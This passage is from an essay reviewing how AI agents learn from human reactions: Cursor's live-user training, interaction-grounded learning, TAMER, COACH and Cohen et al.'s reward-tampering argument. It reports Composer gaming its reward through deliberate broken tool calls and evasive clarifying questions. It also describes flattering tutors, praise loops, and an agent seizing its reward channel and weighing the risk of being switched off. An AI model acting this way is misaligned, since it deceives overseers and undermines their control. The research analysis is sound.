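Votes and hints clearly work better together than apart. The trained model's advantage over the memory tools is less certain, because it nearly disappears when each user has a separate model. For the student alone, Mem0 needed 13.4 sessions and the trained model needed 19.2. Wang and colleagues suspect that sharing a model helps because the three users' preferences are related. A simpler explanation is that a shared model gets training data from three people.

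The preferences were also easy to detect. The student objected to bold text, numbered lists and boxed answers, the teaching assistant wanted comments of at least 100 tokens, and the teacher wanted warm phrases such as "well done!". (The published instructions for the student differ from this description and tell it to ask for clear explanations instead.) Before training, the assistant's comment on one piece of homework was "Correct answer: 189 hours." Afterwards it wrote several paragraphs with emoji, calling the work brilliant and praising how precisely the pupil had converted days to hours. This was a success by the experiment's standard, because the simulated teacher had asked for friendliness, but no part of the reward depended on whether such comments help a pupil learn.

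These simulated users follow fixed instructions and keep asking until they get what they want. A real learner may give up, change her mind, or say that a draft is fine because she hasn't read it. Because the simulated users' instructions are the same in every session, they also cannot show how months of using an assistant affect a person's preferences. The experiment shows that the system can learn a stable preference that a user expresses repeatedly, but not that it would interpret ordinary users correctly. Wang and colleagues warn that misleading or malicious feedback could corrupt a model trained this way, and that the model may absorb private information.

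They also trained agents on tasks without a simulated user, where the next state was a tool's output or a changed screen. Adding the judge's votes on each step to a reward for the final outcome raised performance from 0.19 to 0.25 for agents that call tools, and from 0.31 to 0.33 for agents that operate a graphical interface. The gain for the graphical interface agents is small, and they were tested on tasks they had trained on.

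### Training on live users

Developers with enough customers can avoid simulation. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has trained at least two models on its users' reactions. One of them, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which she accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

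$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best to show a suggestion only when $p$ is above a quarter. The key presses tell Cursor which suggestions people accept, but not how many unwanted suggestions one good one is worth. The reward function sets that rate at three, and somebody had to choose it.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both models had the same number of opportunities, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$) and had fewer bad ones to ignore. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release each version and collect the data for the next update. This speed matters because the training method requires reactions to the current model, and reactions to an older one soon become misleading.

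Tab needs no judge model, since pressing a key is much less ambiguous than a sentence. Not pressing it is harder to interpret. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar open-source system that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. This rule records a rejection even if the programmer is still reading the suggestion carefully when the ten seconds run out.

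Cursor's other model, Composer, carries out longer programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post from March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that the user is much harder to simulate than the computer, and that a simulated user always introduces some error. So they turn real users' reactions into rewards, and can release a new version as often as every five hours. They compared versions by giving them to different users. The new version's code edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and its users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The post doesn't give margins of error.

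Composer also learned to game its reward. The training system originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls when it was likely to fail a task, to avoid the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. The share of responses containing edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward function.

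In both cases, the users' reactions were accurate enough, but the rules that converted events into numbers were faulty. Using a test suite doesn't avoid this problem. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* describes training a later model to rebuild deleted features of a program, with automatic tests deciding the reward, and says that training on artificial tasks at this scale can lead the model to game the reward in unexpected ways.

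Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is a bigger risk with live users but harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users complain, so each attempt to cheat serves as a bug report. Like the commenter's argument against Byrnes, this covers only failures that somebody notices. If a programmer keeps an edit because she hasn't spotted the bug in it, both of Cursor's measures improve. Composer gets its feedback within an hour of an edit, which is often too early for her to have found the bug. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring rarer but clearer feedback, because users will judge a finished result. That should help with some hidden bugs, but not with those that surface a month later.

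### Learning what an unexplained signal means

So far, someone has had to decide in advance what a reaction means. Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021) prove in *Interaction-Grounded Learning* that, under certain assumptions, an agent can discover this for itself. This would be useful, for example, when a user shows annoyance in an unusual way, or when a prosthetic arm has to learn from its wearer's brain signals.

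At each step the agent observes a context $x$ and takes an action $a$. The action succeeds ($r = 1$) or fails ($r = 0$), but the agent never sees $r$, only a signal $y$, such as a recording of the user's voice. The agent has to learn a policy $\pi$ together with a decoder $\psi$, which turns the signal into a guess at the reward between 0 and 1. Xie and colleagues look for the policy and decoder that give the largest gain in decoded reward over a policy known to be bad, such as acting at random. Maximising the decoded reward alone would fail, because a decoder that always outputs 1 would reach the maximum whatever the agent did.

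The central assumption is that $y$ depends on the context and the action only through $r$. A pleased user sounds the same whatever the agent did to please her. If $V(\pi)$ is the policy's true rate of success and $V(\pi,\psi)$ its average decoded reward, it follows that

$$V(\pi,\psi) - V(\pi_{\text{bad}},\psi) = \big(V(\pi) - V(\pi_{\text{bad}})\big)\,\Delta\psi$$

$$\Delta\psi = \mathbb{E}[\psi(y) \mid r=1] - \mathbb{E}[\psi(y) \mid r=0]$$

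The agent can calculate the left side of the first equation from the signals alone. On the right, $\Delta\psi$ measures how well the decoder separates success from failure, and it is the same for every policy. When $\Delta\psi$ is positive, any policy that increases the left side also succeeds more often.

The decoder might still learn the reward with its sign reversed. If an agent always annoyed its user and decoded annoyance as pleasure, both factors would be negative and their product positive. Xie and colleagues therefore also assume that random actions usually fail. If one action in ten is right, the reversed solution can score at most 0.1, while the correct one can score up to 0.9.

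An experiment tested the method on images of handwritten digits. The agent guessed which digit it saw, then received an image of a 1 if it was right and an image of a 0 if it was wrong, but it wasn't told what either image meant. It reached 82% accuracy, compared with 86% for an agent told whether each guess was right and 91% for one trained on the correct answers. The agent's result is impressive, but the experiment guarantees that the method's central assumption holds, because the guess can affect the feedback image only by being right or wrong.

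The assumption fails when an agent can act on the signal directly. Suppose a tutor's reward is decoded from the learner's smiles. An honest tutor's lessons work 60% of the time, and she smiles after 90% of the lessons that work and 20% of those that don't, so the average decoded reward is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.62$. A flattering tutor's lessons work only 30% of the time, but she smiles after 90% of them whether or not they work, so its average decoded reward is 0.9. The decoder hasn't changed, but $\Delta\psi$ is 0.7 for the honest tutor and 0 for the flatterer, so we can no longer treat $\Delta\psi$ as the same for every policy.

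Learning the decoder at the same time makes this problem worse. Suppose one of a robot's ten actions is to wave its arm in front of the camera that records its user's face. The robot could wave every time and adopt a decoder that outputs 1 whenever the arm is in view. The decoded reward is then 1, compared with 0.1 for random actions, a difference of 0.9. That equals the best score the robot could get by pleasing the user and decoding the reward from their expressions, and any noise in those expressions lowers that score. The method would then select waving, even though it doesn't please the user.

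Later work relaxes the assumption or tries to enforce it. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) lets the signal depend on the action as well as the hidden reward, though still not on the context. A decoder could then learn that a smile means less after a compliment. Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, train the decoder so that, once the reward is known, the signal carries as little further information as possible about the context and action. They report better results than earlier methods in several simulated settings. But neither approach can recover information missing from the signal. If flattery makes the learner smile equally often after good and bad lessons, a decoder cannot tell from her smiles which lessons worked.

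*Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2022), which applies the method to recommending content, cites a proof that learning is impossible without assumptions connecting the signal to the reward. It adds that a reward with only two values cannot separate users who dislike an item from users who just ignore it. This seriously limits learning from ordinary behaviour, because most people ignore most of what a website shows them.

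### A task that no such reward expresses

Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no such reward exists for some tasks, so even a perfect reading of every event would not be enough for those tasks. Their smallest example has two states and two actions, and the task is to take each action in exactly one of the states.

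In the tutor's case, suppose lessons alternate between Mondays and Thursdays, and each can be a drill or a conversation. The school wants one of each every week and doesn't mind the order. The state records only which day it is. Let $f$ be the total discounted reward from all the Monday lessons and $g$ the total from all the Thursday lessons, given the kind of lesson the tutor chooses for that day. Writing $D$ for drill and $C$ for conversation, the two acceptable policies earn $f(D)+g(C)$ and $f(C)+g(D)$, and the two unacceptable ones earn $f(D)+g(D)$ and $f(C)+g(C)$. But

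$$[f(D)+g(C)] + [f(C)+g(D)] = [f(D)+g(D)] + [f(C)+g(C)]$$

The two acceptable policies together earn exactly as much as the two unacceptable ones, so they cannot both earn more than either unacceptable policy. This is true whatever numbers the school chooses and whatever the discount factor is.

The result depends on what counts as the state. If the school adds a record of the previous lesson to the state, it can reward the tutor for doing something different, and the problem disappears. Abel and colleagues concentrate on Markov rewards partly because a reward that can depend on the whole history becomes very hard to learn as the history grows. They also provide an efficient method that finds a suitable Markov reward for a given task in a known, finite environment, or determines that none exists. They tested it on random tasks in small environments, and under nearly all the conditions they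 tried, some tasks could not be expressed, so the problem also arises outside contrived examples. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) extends this work to tasks with several objectives, risk-sensitive tasks, and "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does.

People can sometimes supply history that the judge lacks. A learner who had drills on Monday may write "not drills again" on Thursday, and even a judge that sees only the latest lesson and her reply can score that −1. This is an advantage of having human teachers in the reward process, although it depends on the learner noticing the repetition and mentioning it.

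### Reward or evidence

A reply does not have to serve as a reward at all. An agent can treat it as evidence about what the person wants, and then choose actions in light of what it has learned. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe a general way to do this. They treat each piece of behaviour as a choice $c$ from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$, many of which the person may never have considered explicitly. A grounding function $\phi$ translates each option into a course of events that a reward function $r$ can evaluate. The person usually picks the option with the higher reward, but not always:

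$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\phi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\phi(c'))\big)}$$

The larger $\beta$ is, the more reliably she chooses what is best by her own standards. The agent starts with a probability for each reward function she might have, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule when it sees what she does.

The learner who said "Fine, I'll finish it myself" chose to write the rest of the email herself rather than let the tutor do it. Suppose the tutor had thought it equally likely that she wanted practice and that she just wanted the email written. If she wants practice, writing it herself is worth 1 to her and leaving it to the tutor is worth 0, and if she only wants the email, these values are reversed. With $\beta = 1$, she would choose to write it herself with probability 0.73 in the first case and 0.27 in the second. After her reply,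 the tutor should therefore put the probability that she wants practice at 0.73.

If the tutor had just crashed, however, she had to write the rest herself. The tutor could not learn from her reply which she preferred, so the probability should stay at 0.5. Jeon and colleagues warn that an agent can get the set of options wrong, because it usually has to guess them. But the assumption is at least explicit, whereas a judge that votes +1 or −1 makes a similar assumption without stating it.

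The same approach applies to signals that look like plain rewards. In Jeon and colleagues' account, a person who gives a robot −1 shows that she expected, and would have preferred, some other behaviour. If she switches the robot off, she shows that stopping was better than what it was about to do. The robot can use what it learns from these signals in situations where nobody rewards it or switches it off.

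An agent can also find evidence of what people want in the state of its surroundings, before anything reacts to it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, start from the fact that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of a house of cards, which must have taken somebody a lot of effort to build, so a robot can infer that it shouldn't knock it down. In another example, a person asks a robot to go to a purple door, and the shortest route would break a vase. A reward for reaching the door would not stop the robot, but the intact vase is evidence that people have been taking care to avoid it. Shah and colleagues' algorithm makes such inferences by reasoning about what people must have done before the robot arrived. A scheme that rewards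 only reactions to the robot could not use this evidence and would have nothing to score until the vase broke.

Using events as evidence also changes what the agent gains by causing them. A tutor rewarded for smiles gets more reward from every additional smile, however it obtains it, while a tutor that uses smiles to infer whether its lessons are working learns nothing from a smile it would have produced whether or not they worked. Assistance games, a family of designs built on such inference, are appealing partly for this reason. But the advantage depends on the tutor accurately modeling why the learner smiled. If the model leaves out the effect of flattery, the tutor will conclude that the learner values its flattering lessons and will give her more of them.

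## Do human teachers give rewards that an agent can safely maximise?

An agent that maximises people's rewards might go wrong even without flattery. Suppose the tutor doesn't try to change its learner's opinions, she reacts honestly, and the school's software reads every reaction correctly. The tutor will still try to accumulate as much reward as it can. This works if people give reward the way a video game gives points, by a fixed rule under which a higher total means better play. Research since the 2000s has found that people teaching a machine mostly don't reward it by such a rule.

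### A robot that bakes

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. The robot could move around a small kitchen, pick things up, put them down and use one thing on another. Participants could communicate with it only by dragging the mouse to send a reward between −1 and 1, which they could do at any moment. The robot used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how much discounted reward will follow from each action, with a discount factor of 0.75.

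Participants could click on an object to indicate that a reward was about it. The instructions described these messages as feedback, which the algorithm takes to be about past actions. But 15 of the 18 participants rewarded a bowl or tray that was still empty on the shelf. There was nothing yet to reward, so they presumably wanted the robot to pick the object up next. The algorithm could not use these rewards as advice, and credited them to what the robot had already done.

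People also gave mostly positive rewards (69.8% on average), and most people already did so in the first quarter of training, when the robot was still doing badly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage the robot, or that they gave up on punishment because it had no visible effect. People gave more rewards per action as the session went on, apparently because they noticed that their feedback was helping.

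Despite these habits, all but one of the participants taught the robot to bake. But the robot gave little weight to distant rewards. Its discount factor was 0.75, so a reward ten steps away counted for only about 6% of its full value.

### TAMER

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, proposed an agent that doesn't look ahead, reasoning that the trainer already does. Someone teaching a car to drive will scold it for heading towards a wall before it crashes. Her reward already takes the long-term effects into account, so the agent can treat it as a label on what it has just done.

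Their method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), learns a model $\hat{H}(s,a)$ that predicts the reward the trainer would give for action $a$ in state $s$. The agent then picks

$$a = \arg\max_{a} \hat{H}(s,a)$$

which is what a reinforcement learning agent would do with a discount factor of 0. When a reward arrives, the agent compares it with the prediction and adjusts the model. When no reward arrives, it leaves the model alone, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention. In two test tasks, people with no special training taught TAMER agents a good policy in fewer attempts than agents needed to learn one by themselves.

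The drawback is that the trainer has to supply all the foresight. A TAMER agent learns which actions she likes but not what they are for, so she has to correct it again whenever circumstances change. A more far-sighted agent could learn from her rewards that she wants it to reach the door, and find another route if somebody moved a sofa into its path.

### Circling for praise

Knox and Stone (2014) noticed in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that everyone who had trained agents on human reward had made them unusually short-sighted. Designers rarely set the discount factor below 0.9 when they wrote the reward function by hand, but projects with human trainers had mostly used values between 0 and 0.9. The one project that used 0.99 had time steps of 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away kept only about 13% of its value.

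Knox and Stone's explanation starts from people's tendency to give more praise than punishment. They studied 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill, and 45 had given more positive reward than negative. The 45 included eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear even ten lines a game.

Suppose a trainer wants a robot to walk to a door, and praises it whenever it seems to be doing well. The robot finds a loop that brings it back to where it started and earns an average of 0.5 a step. Reaching the door earns 1 and ends the task. The loop is worth

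$$0.5 + 0.5\gamma + 0.5\gamma^2 + \cdots = \frac{0.5}{1-\gamma}$$

which is more than 1 whenever $\gamma$ is greater than 0.5. At 0.9 the loop is worth 5, and at 0.99 it is worth 50. Circling for a while and then going to the door doesn't pay either, because each time the robot comes round it faces the same choice and the loop is still worth more. A robot that maximises its return will therefore never finish.

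Knox and Stone call such loops positive circuits. The trainer could in principle make reaching the door more rewarding than looping, but with a discount factor of 0.99, the reward for reaching it would have to exceed 50, a hundred times her praise for an ordinary step. She could also punish the robot for turning back, but she would have to teach in a strange way, making sure that no loop anywhere gave a net positive reward.

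### What happened when agents looked further ahead

Knox and Stone first tested this with recorded rewards. They took models of 19 people's rewards from the hill-climbing task, in which a car has to rock back and forth between two slopes to reach the top, and trained new agents on them with various discount factors. With no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), agents got the worst possible score with all 19 models because they never reached the top in the time allowed. At 0.99, the same happened with 18 of the 19. Yet for all 19 models, agents collected more predicted human reward per attempt at a discount factor of 1 than at 0, even though they were worse at climbing the hill.

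But the original trainers had been teaching a TAMER agent, and might have rewarded a far-sighted one differently. So Knox and Stone recruited people online to train a robot in real time to find water as fast as possible in a maze of 30 squares. They randomly assigned each person a robot with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, and kept the data of 42 trainers. Success declined steadily as the discount factor rose, and the difference in success between discount factors of 0 and 1 was statistically significant ($p = 0.0006$). The rewards of 35 of the 42 trainers contained at least one positive circuit.

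Trainers did adapt. At discount factors of 0.99 and above, most gave more punishment than praise, and the robots that reached the water had generally received the least praise relative to punishment. One trainer, whose robot had a discount factor of 0.9, remarked that it responded only to the punishment key. This makes sense for a robot that stays in the maze to collect praise. If its rewards there are negative on balance, it does better by finishing. But a trainer who punishes everything can no longer show the robot which ways of ending the task are good.

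Changing the task worked much better. In another experiment, the robot returned to the start when it reached the water and kept receiving rewards, so finishing no longer meant losing future rewards. Extra praise is also less harmful in a task that never ends. If the trainer adds 1 to every reward, the robot gets the extra 1 at every step whatever it does, whereas in a task that ends it can collect more by delaying the finish. The robot now benefits from looping only if this earns reward faster, roughly speaking, than going to the water repeatedly.

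In this version, robots with discount factors below 1 all did about equally well. Knox and Stone then blocked the best route for the successfully trained robots. At a discount factor of 0.99, 9 of 19 robots still found the water, compared with 1 of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower values. When they started the 0.99 robots from squares off the usual route, 18 of the 19 reached the water from every one. These far-sighted robots had learned both the goal and the route from their trainers' rewards, which is what one would want from a more capable agent.

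These robots, however, could recalculate the value of all 30 squares about 40 times between steps. No agent can do that in a world of realistic size, so most algorithms concentrate on situations close to the current one. When Knox and Stone tried an agent that does this in the endless version of the maze, it typically took 250 steps to first find the water, compared with 70 for the agent that recalculated every square. They suspect that praise was again the cause, because the squares near the robot had collected positive values while unvisited ones were still at zero, so the robot preferred to stay where it was.

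A final experiment added a pit to the maze. In the version that ended when the robot reached the water or the pit, the less thorough planner was more successful than the thorough one, probably because it was worse at finding the loops. Less thorough planning can help an agent when its objective is flawed.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants capable agents to learn from people's reactions. Such agents are meant to plan far ahead, but when a task ended at the goal, looking further ahead made the agents in these experiments worse at it, because they treated praise as something to accumulate. The robots were simple and the trainers had only two keys, so the exact results won't carry over to other systems. But any agent that can keep collecting praise by not finishing can earn more reward by looping than by reaching the goal.

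### Praise as a message

People might create these loops by accident, out of generosity. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, tested another possibility, that people don't mean their rewards as incentives. They asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without stepping into the garden. Each dog made a single move, and the participant responded on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1).

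The researchers then added up the responses for a dog that walks up the path and returns to its starting point through the garden. The total for this six-step detour averaged 1.20, and it was positive for 36 of the 39 people. Only one person gave rewards in a pattern that suited a dog trying to maximise them.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) give a fuller account of this research in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. Their participants used reward and punishment about equally, but a dog can still gain reward from a loop if it earns more praise each time it walks up the path than it loses on the way back. When asked, 35 of the 39 said that a dog would rather have two scoldings and then four praises than nothing, so most people thought dogs could value such a trade.

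In a further experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight days, with its improvement scripted in advance. On the last day the dog walked the detour, and 24 of the 37 still gave it a net positive reward for doing so. When another group saw a dog perform perfectly for seven straight days, the average reward for the detour was no longer clearly above zero, although people still rewarded the correct steps. So teachers do wean a learner off rewards, but slowly enough to leave plenty of time for a learner to exploit them.

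Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards to communicate. They give a dog a treat to tell it that it has just done the right thing, and they expect the dog to want to do the right thing. People on the receiving end seem to see it similarly. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it conveys the message.

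The experiments are stronger evidence against the incentive theory than for any exact account of what people mean by their rewards. One group, 16 of the 39 teachers, rewarded nearly every step onto the path, even when the dog was walking away from the house. They may have wanted to teach it to stay on the path first and find the house later. An agent that took each reward to mean "correct action" would misunderstand them too.

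### COACH

TAMER also assumes that a reward shows whether an action is right, and largely ignores how well the agent was doing before. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found that people praised or criticised the same action depending on the agent's earlier behaviour. They told participants that a virtual dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at reaching a goal without crossing some green squares, and the dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took a safe but indirect route. On a scale from −50 to 50, its first step received an average of +9.8 from people who had seen the bad dog, −18.3 from those who had seen the alright dog and −10.8 from those who had seen the good one.

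MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage of an action,

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the agent's expected return from state $s$ if it follows its current policy $\pi$, and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is its expected return if it takes action $a$ first and then follows the policy. Suppose a drill is worth 2 to the learner, a role play 5 and a phone call to Bologna 8. If the tutor has always set drills, a role play has an advantage of 3 and deserves praise. Once the tutor regularly arranges phone calls, the same role play has an advantage of −3.

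Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the trainer's feedback $f$ directly as an estimate of the advantage. After each action it changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_{\theta}\,\pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Praise makes the action more likely and punishment makes it less likely. If the feedback really equals the advantage, the policy converges to one that no small change can improve.

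COACH also deals with the loops, because its agent doesn't plan how to collect more praise. Praise for a correct step only makes the agent more likely to take that step again in the same situation. Once an agent has learned the best policy, every correct action has an advantage of 0 and every wrong one has a negative advantage, so even an agent that tried to maximise this feedback would gain nothing by circling.

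Real feedback fits this theory only roughly. An alright dog that behaves as it always has should get 0, but people gave it −18.3, perhaps because it had ignored two rounds of training. The trainers in Ho and colleagues' experiments were also still praising correct steps after a week of perfect performance.

MacGlashan and colleagues also tried COACH on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. It learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned three of the five and tended to forget earlier lessons. In one test, the trainer taught the TAMER robot to stay near a ball by rapidly pressing the reward button many times. When she later rewarded it just once for staying, it drove off. The single press was so much weaker than the earlier burst that it lowered the predicted reward for staying below that for moving. This shows a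 weakness of treating praise as a quantity to predict. But the comparison rests on a single trainer, who was one of the paper's co-authors. She tapered off praise for behaviour the robot had already learned, which COACH supports but TAMER doesn't.

### What later systems kept

Researchers soon extended COACH to larger neural networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes a version that learns in the game Minecraft from raw images and a trainer's feedback. However, *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls the problems used to test this version simplistic.

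Most of the newer systems described earlier don't use a trainer who watches every step and presses a button to give rewards, but they keep several ideas from that work. Many methods still fit a model of people's rewards, as TAMER did. OpenClaw-RL turns a user's reply into both a vote and a hint, which separates the judgement and guidance that Sophie's teachers had to combine in one signal. Unlike COACH, it doesn't account for what the agent did before, so its judge model cannot distinguish a good draft from a bad one that has improved when a user says "much better".

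OpenClaw-RL and Cursor have also kept the short horizon, rewarding a model according to how users react soon after it acts. A model trained this way has little to gain from prolonging a conversation, so the short horizon is a safeguard, whether or not the designers chose it for that reason.

Silver and Sutton want agents to pursue distant goals in an environment that includes people. Suppose an agent tutors a learner through an Italian course that takes 200 exchanges and ends with an exam worth up to 10 points. The discount factor has to be about 0.9965 for the exam to keep half its value at the start of the course. With that discount factor, a tutor that can keep putting off the exam can earn a discounted total of about 145 points from a learner who gives an average of 0.5 points of praise per exchange. The school could let each course lead straight into another, so that the tutor would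 lose no reward by finishing one. But in Knox and Stone's maze, this remedy worked reliably only for a planner that could keep track of every square.

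## Can an agent tell what its reward is meant to refer to?

If people use praise to tell a learner that it has done the right thing, the learner has to work out what the praise refers to. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that an advanced agent can never settle this by observation. Suppose people send it a large reward because something in the world pleases them. The agent may conclude that what pleased them was sending the reward, and nothing it could observe would prove this wrong. It would then have a reason to take control of how the reward reaches it.

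### A box, a camera and a sheet of paper

Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in a Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box correctly displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. This removes the problem of choosing what to measure, so anything that still goes wrong must have another cause. A camera films the box, software reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Nobody can give the agent a finished model of the real world, so it has to learn how its actions affect the reward.

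The agent can explain its past rewards in at least two ways. On what Cohen calls the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box. On the proximal model, it equals the number the camera records. ("Distal" means far from the agent's own computation, and "proximal" means close to it.) If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have always matched, so the agent's history fits both models equally well, and more experience of the same kind won't show which is right.

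An agent can use a sheet of paper to test two models of its reward. In the distal model, the reward is the number on a box, and in the proximal model, it is the number the agent's camera sees. If the box shows 0.4 and the agent holds a paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera, the distal model predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent receives 1. According to an article in The Conversation about the argument, past rewards then no longer all match the number on the box, and the agent would go on to maximise the number its camera sees.

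An agent can use tests like this to separate a reward from its distant cause, but not from the fact of receiving it. Each such test moves the cause in the agent's best explanation closer to the agent. For example, if it later interferes with the cable behind the camera, it can also refute the camera model, in favour of one about the signal in the cable.

By stipulation, an agent convinced of the distal model can get more reward only by improving the world. An agent convinced of the proximal model can put the number 1 in front of the camera and keep anyone from taking it away.

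### Six assumptions

Cohen and colleagues do not claim that every agent would behave like this. In the interview, Cohen sets out six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment, including where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person does.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it understands the value of information.
3. It does not start out thinking that the distal model is far more likely than the proximal one.
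4. It can test the two models at little cost.
5. Its range of actions is rich enough that some course of action would give it lasting control over its reward.
6. If it can win a contest against a less capable opponent, it probably will.

The first four assumptions imply that the agent would run the test and then aim to control its reward. The much stronger conclusion that this would be catastrophic also requires the last two. Such an agent could always use more energy to better protect its camera against asteroids, cosmic rays and human interference. People need energy too, for example to grow food, and they would lose the competition for it.

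It may seem odd that an agent with a good income of reward would bother with the paper. Let $p$ be the probability it gives the proximal model, $g$ the extra reward per step it could get if that model is true, $N$ the number of steps left and $c$ the cost of the test. Ignoring discounting, the test is worth running when

$$p\,g\,N > c$$

With $p = 0.1$, $g = 1$ and $N = 1{,}000$, the expected gain is 100. A test that reduces reward by 5 is clearly worthwhile, and would remain so until $p$ fell to 0.005, so an agent can have good reason to test a hypothesis it thinks is almost certainly false.

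The result depends heavily on how far the agent looks ahead. With five steps left, the expected gain from the test is 0.5. With a thousand steps left but a discount factor of 0.9, the extra rewards are worth about 10 in total, so the expected gain is 1, which is too small to justify the test. For this reason, Cohen accepts that a sufficiently short-sighted agent is an exception.

The calculation also leaves out the chance of getting caught. Suppose honest work earns 0.5 a step, and the agent's owners have a probability $q$ of noticing the test and switching the agent off. The expected net gain is then $100(1-q) - 500q - 5$, which is negative once $q$ exceeds about 0.16. Cohen makes a related point. He doubts that moderately advanced agents would cause a smaller version of the same disaster, because he thinks people would shut down anything that looked bad, so an agent planning for long-term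 reward would avoid doing it. This is too reassuring, because people can only react to what they notice, and one altered digit in a school's records is much harder to notice than a sheet of paper in front of a camera.

Cohen grants that the assumption about initial plausibility fails for a chess program. "I get reward when I win" is a far simpler hypothesis than "I am on a planet with a computer that simulates chess and rewards me when it registers a win". A rational agent would ignore the second hypothesis, and it is hard to see how the agent could test it by making chess moves. But a broad range of duties makes the ambiguity worse, because an agent that already has to understand computers and cameras to do its job needs little more to form the proximal hypothesis that its reward depends on what the machine registers.

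One of the interviewers suggests that designers could resolve it by holding up the paper during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that they would need some signal for this, such as a button. The agent could then believe that its reward is the number the camera sees except when someone presses the button, which again fits all the data. But that hypothesis is a little more complicated than the original one, and he thinks that enough steps like this might make an agent disregard the proximal model altogether. He would like somebody to find out whether they do.

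### Knowledge, mark or record

The tutor's reward process has more places to stop than the magic box does. The school wants its reward for the exam to refer to what the learner knows. It could equally refer to the marker's verdict, to the figure in the school's record or to the number that the tutor receives. In an ordinary year these all agree, but schools make mistakes:

| What happens | What she knows | Mark | Stored record | Reward received |
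|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary exam | 70% | 70 | 70 | 7.0 |
| The exam asks for a letter she has memorised | 20% | 90 | 90 | 9.0 |
| The clerk types 91 instead of 19 | 19% | 19 | 91 | 9.1 |

The ordinary exam fits every hypothesis. The memorised letter counts against the idea that reward tracks knowledge, and the typing error counts against the idea that it tracks the mark. The idea that reward tracks the stored record fits all three cases. The tutor can learn this from the school's own errors, without running an experiment. A single mistyped mark could pass for noise. The tutor might also think it had misjudged the learner, since it can only infer what she knows from her answers, but that would be harder to believe after twenty such surprises.

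Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes designers who want to train an agent to put an apricot on a plate. A person presses a reward button whenever she sees one there. A capable agent could also get the reward in ways the designers didn't intend, such as making a fake apricot, seizing the button, changing how a press of the button registers, or taking over the channel that carries the reward.

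To isolate the problem, the page proposes a toy version, which it describes as untested. Let $E_{1,t}$ be 1 if there is an apricot on the plate at time $t$ and 0 otherwise, and let $R_t$ be the reward. During training, the designers limit the agent's actions so that it can't affect the variables that would interfere with the reward. Then

$$R_t = E_{1,t}$$

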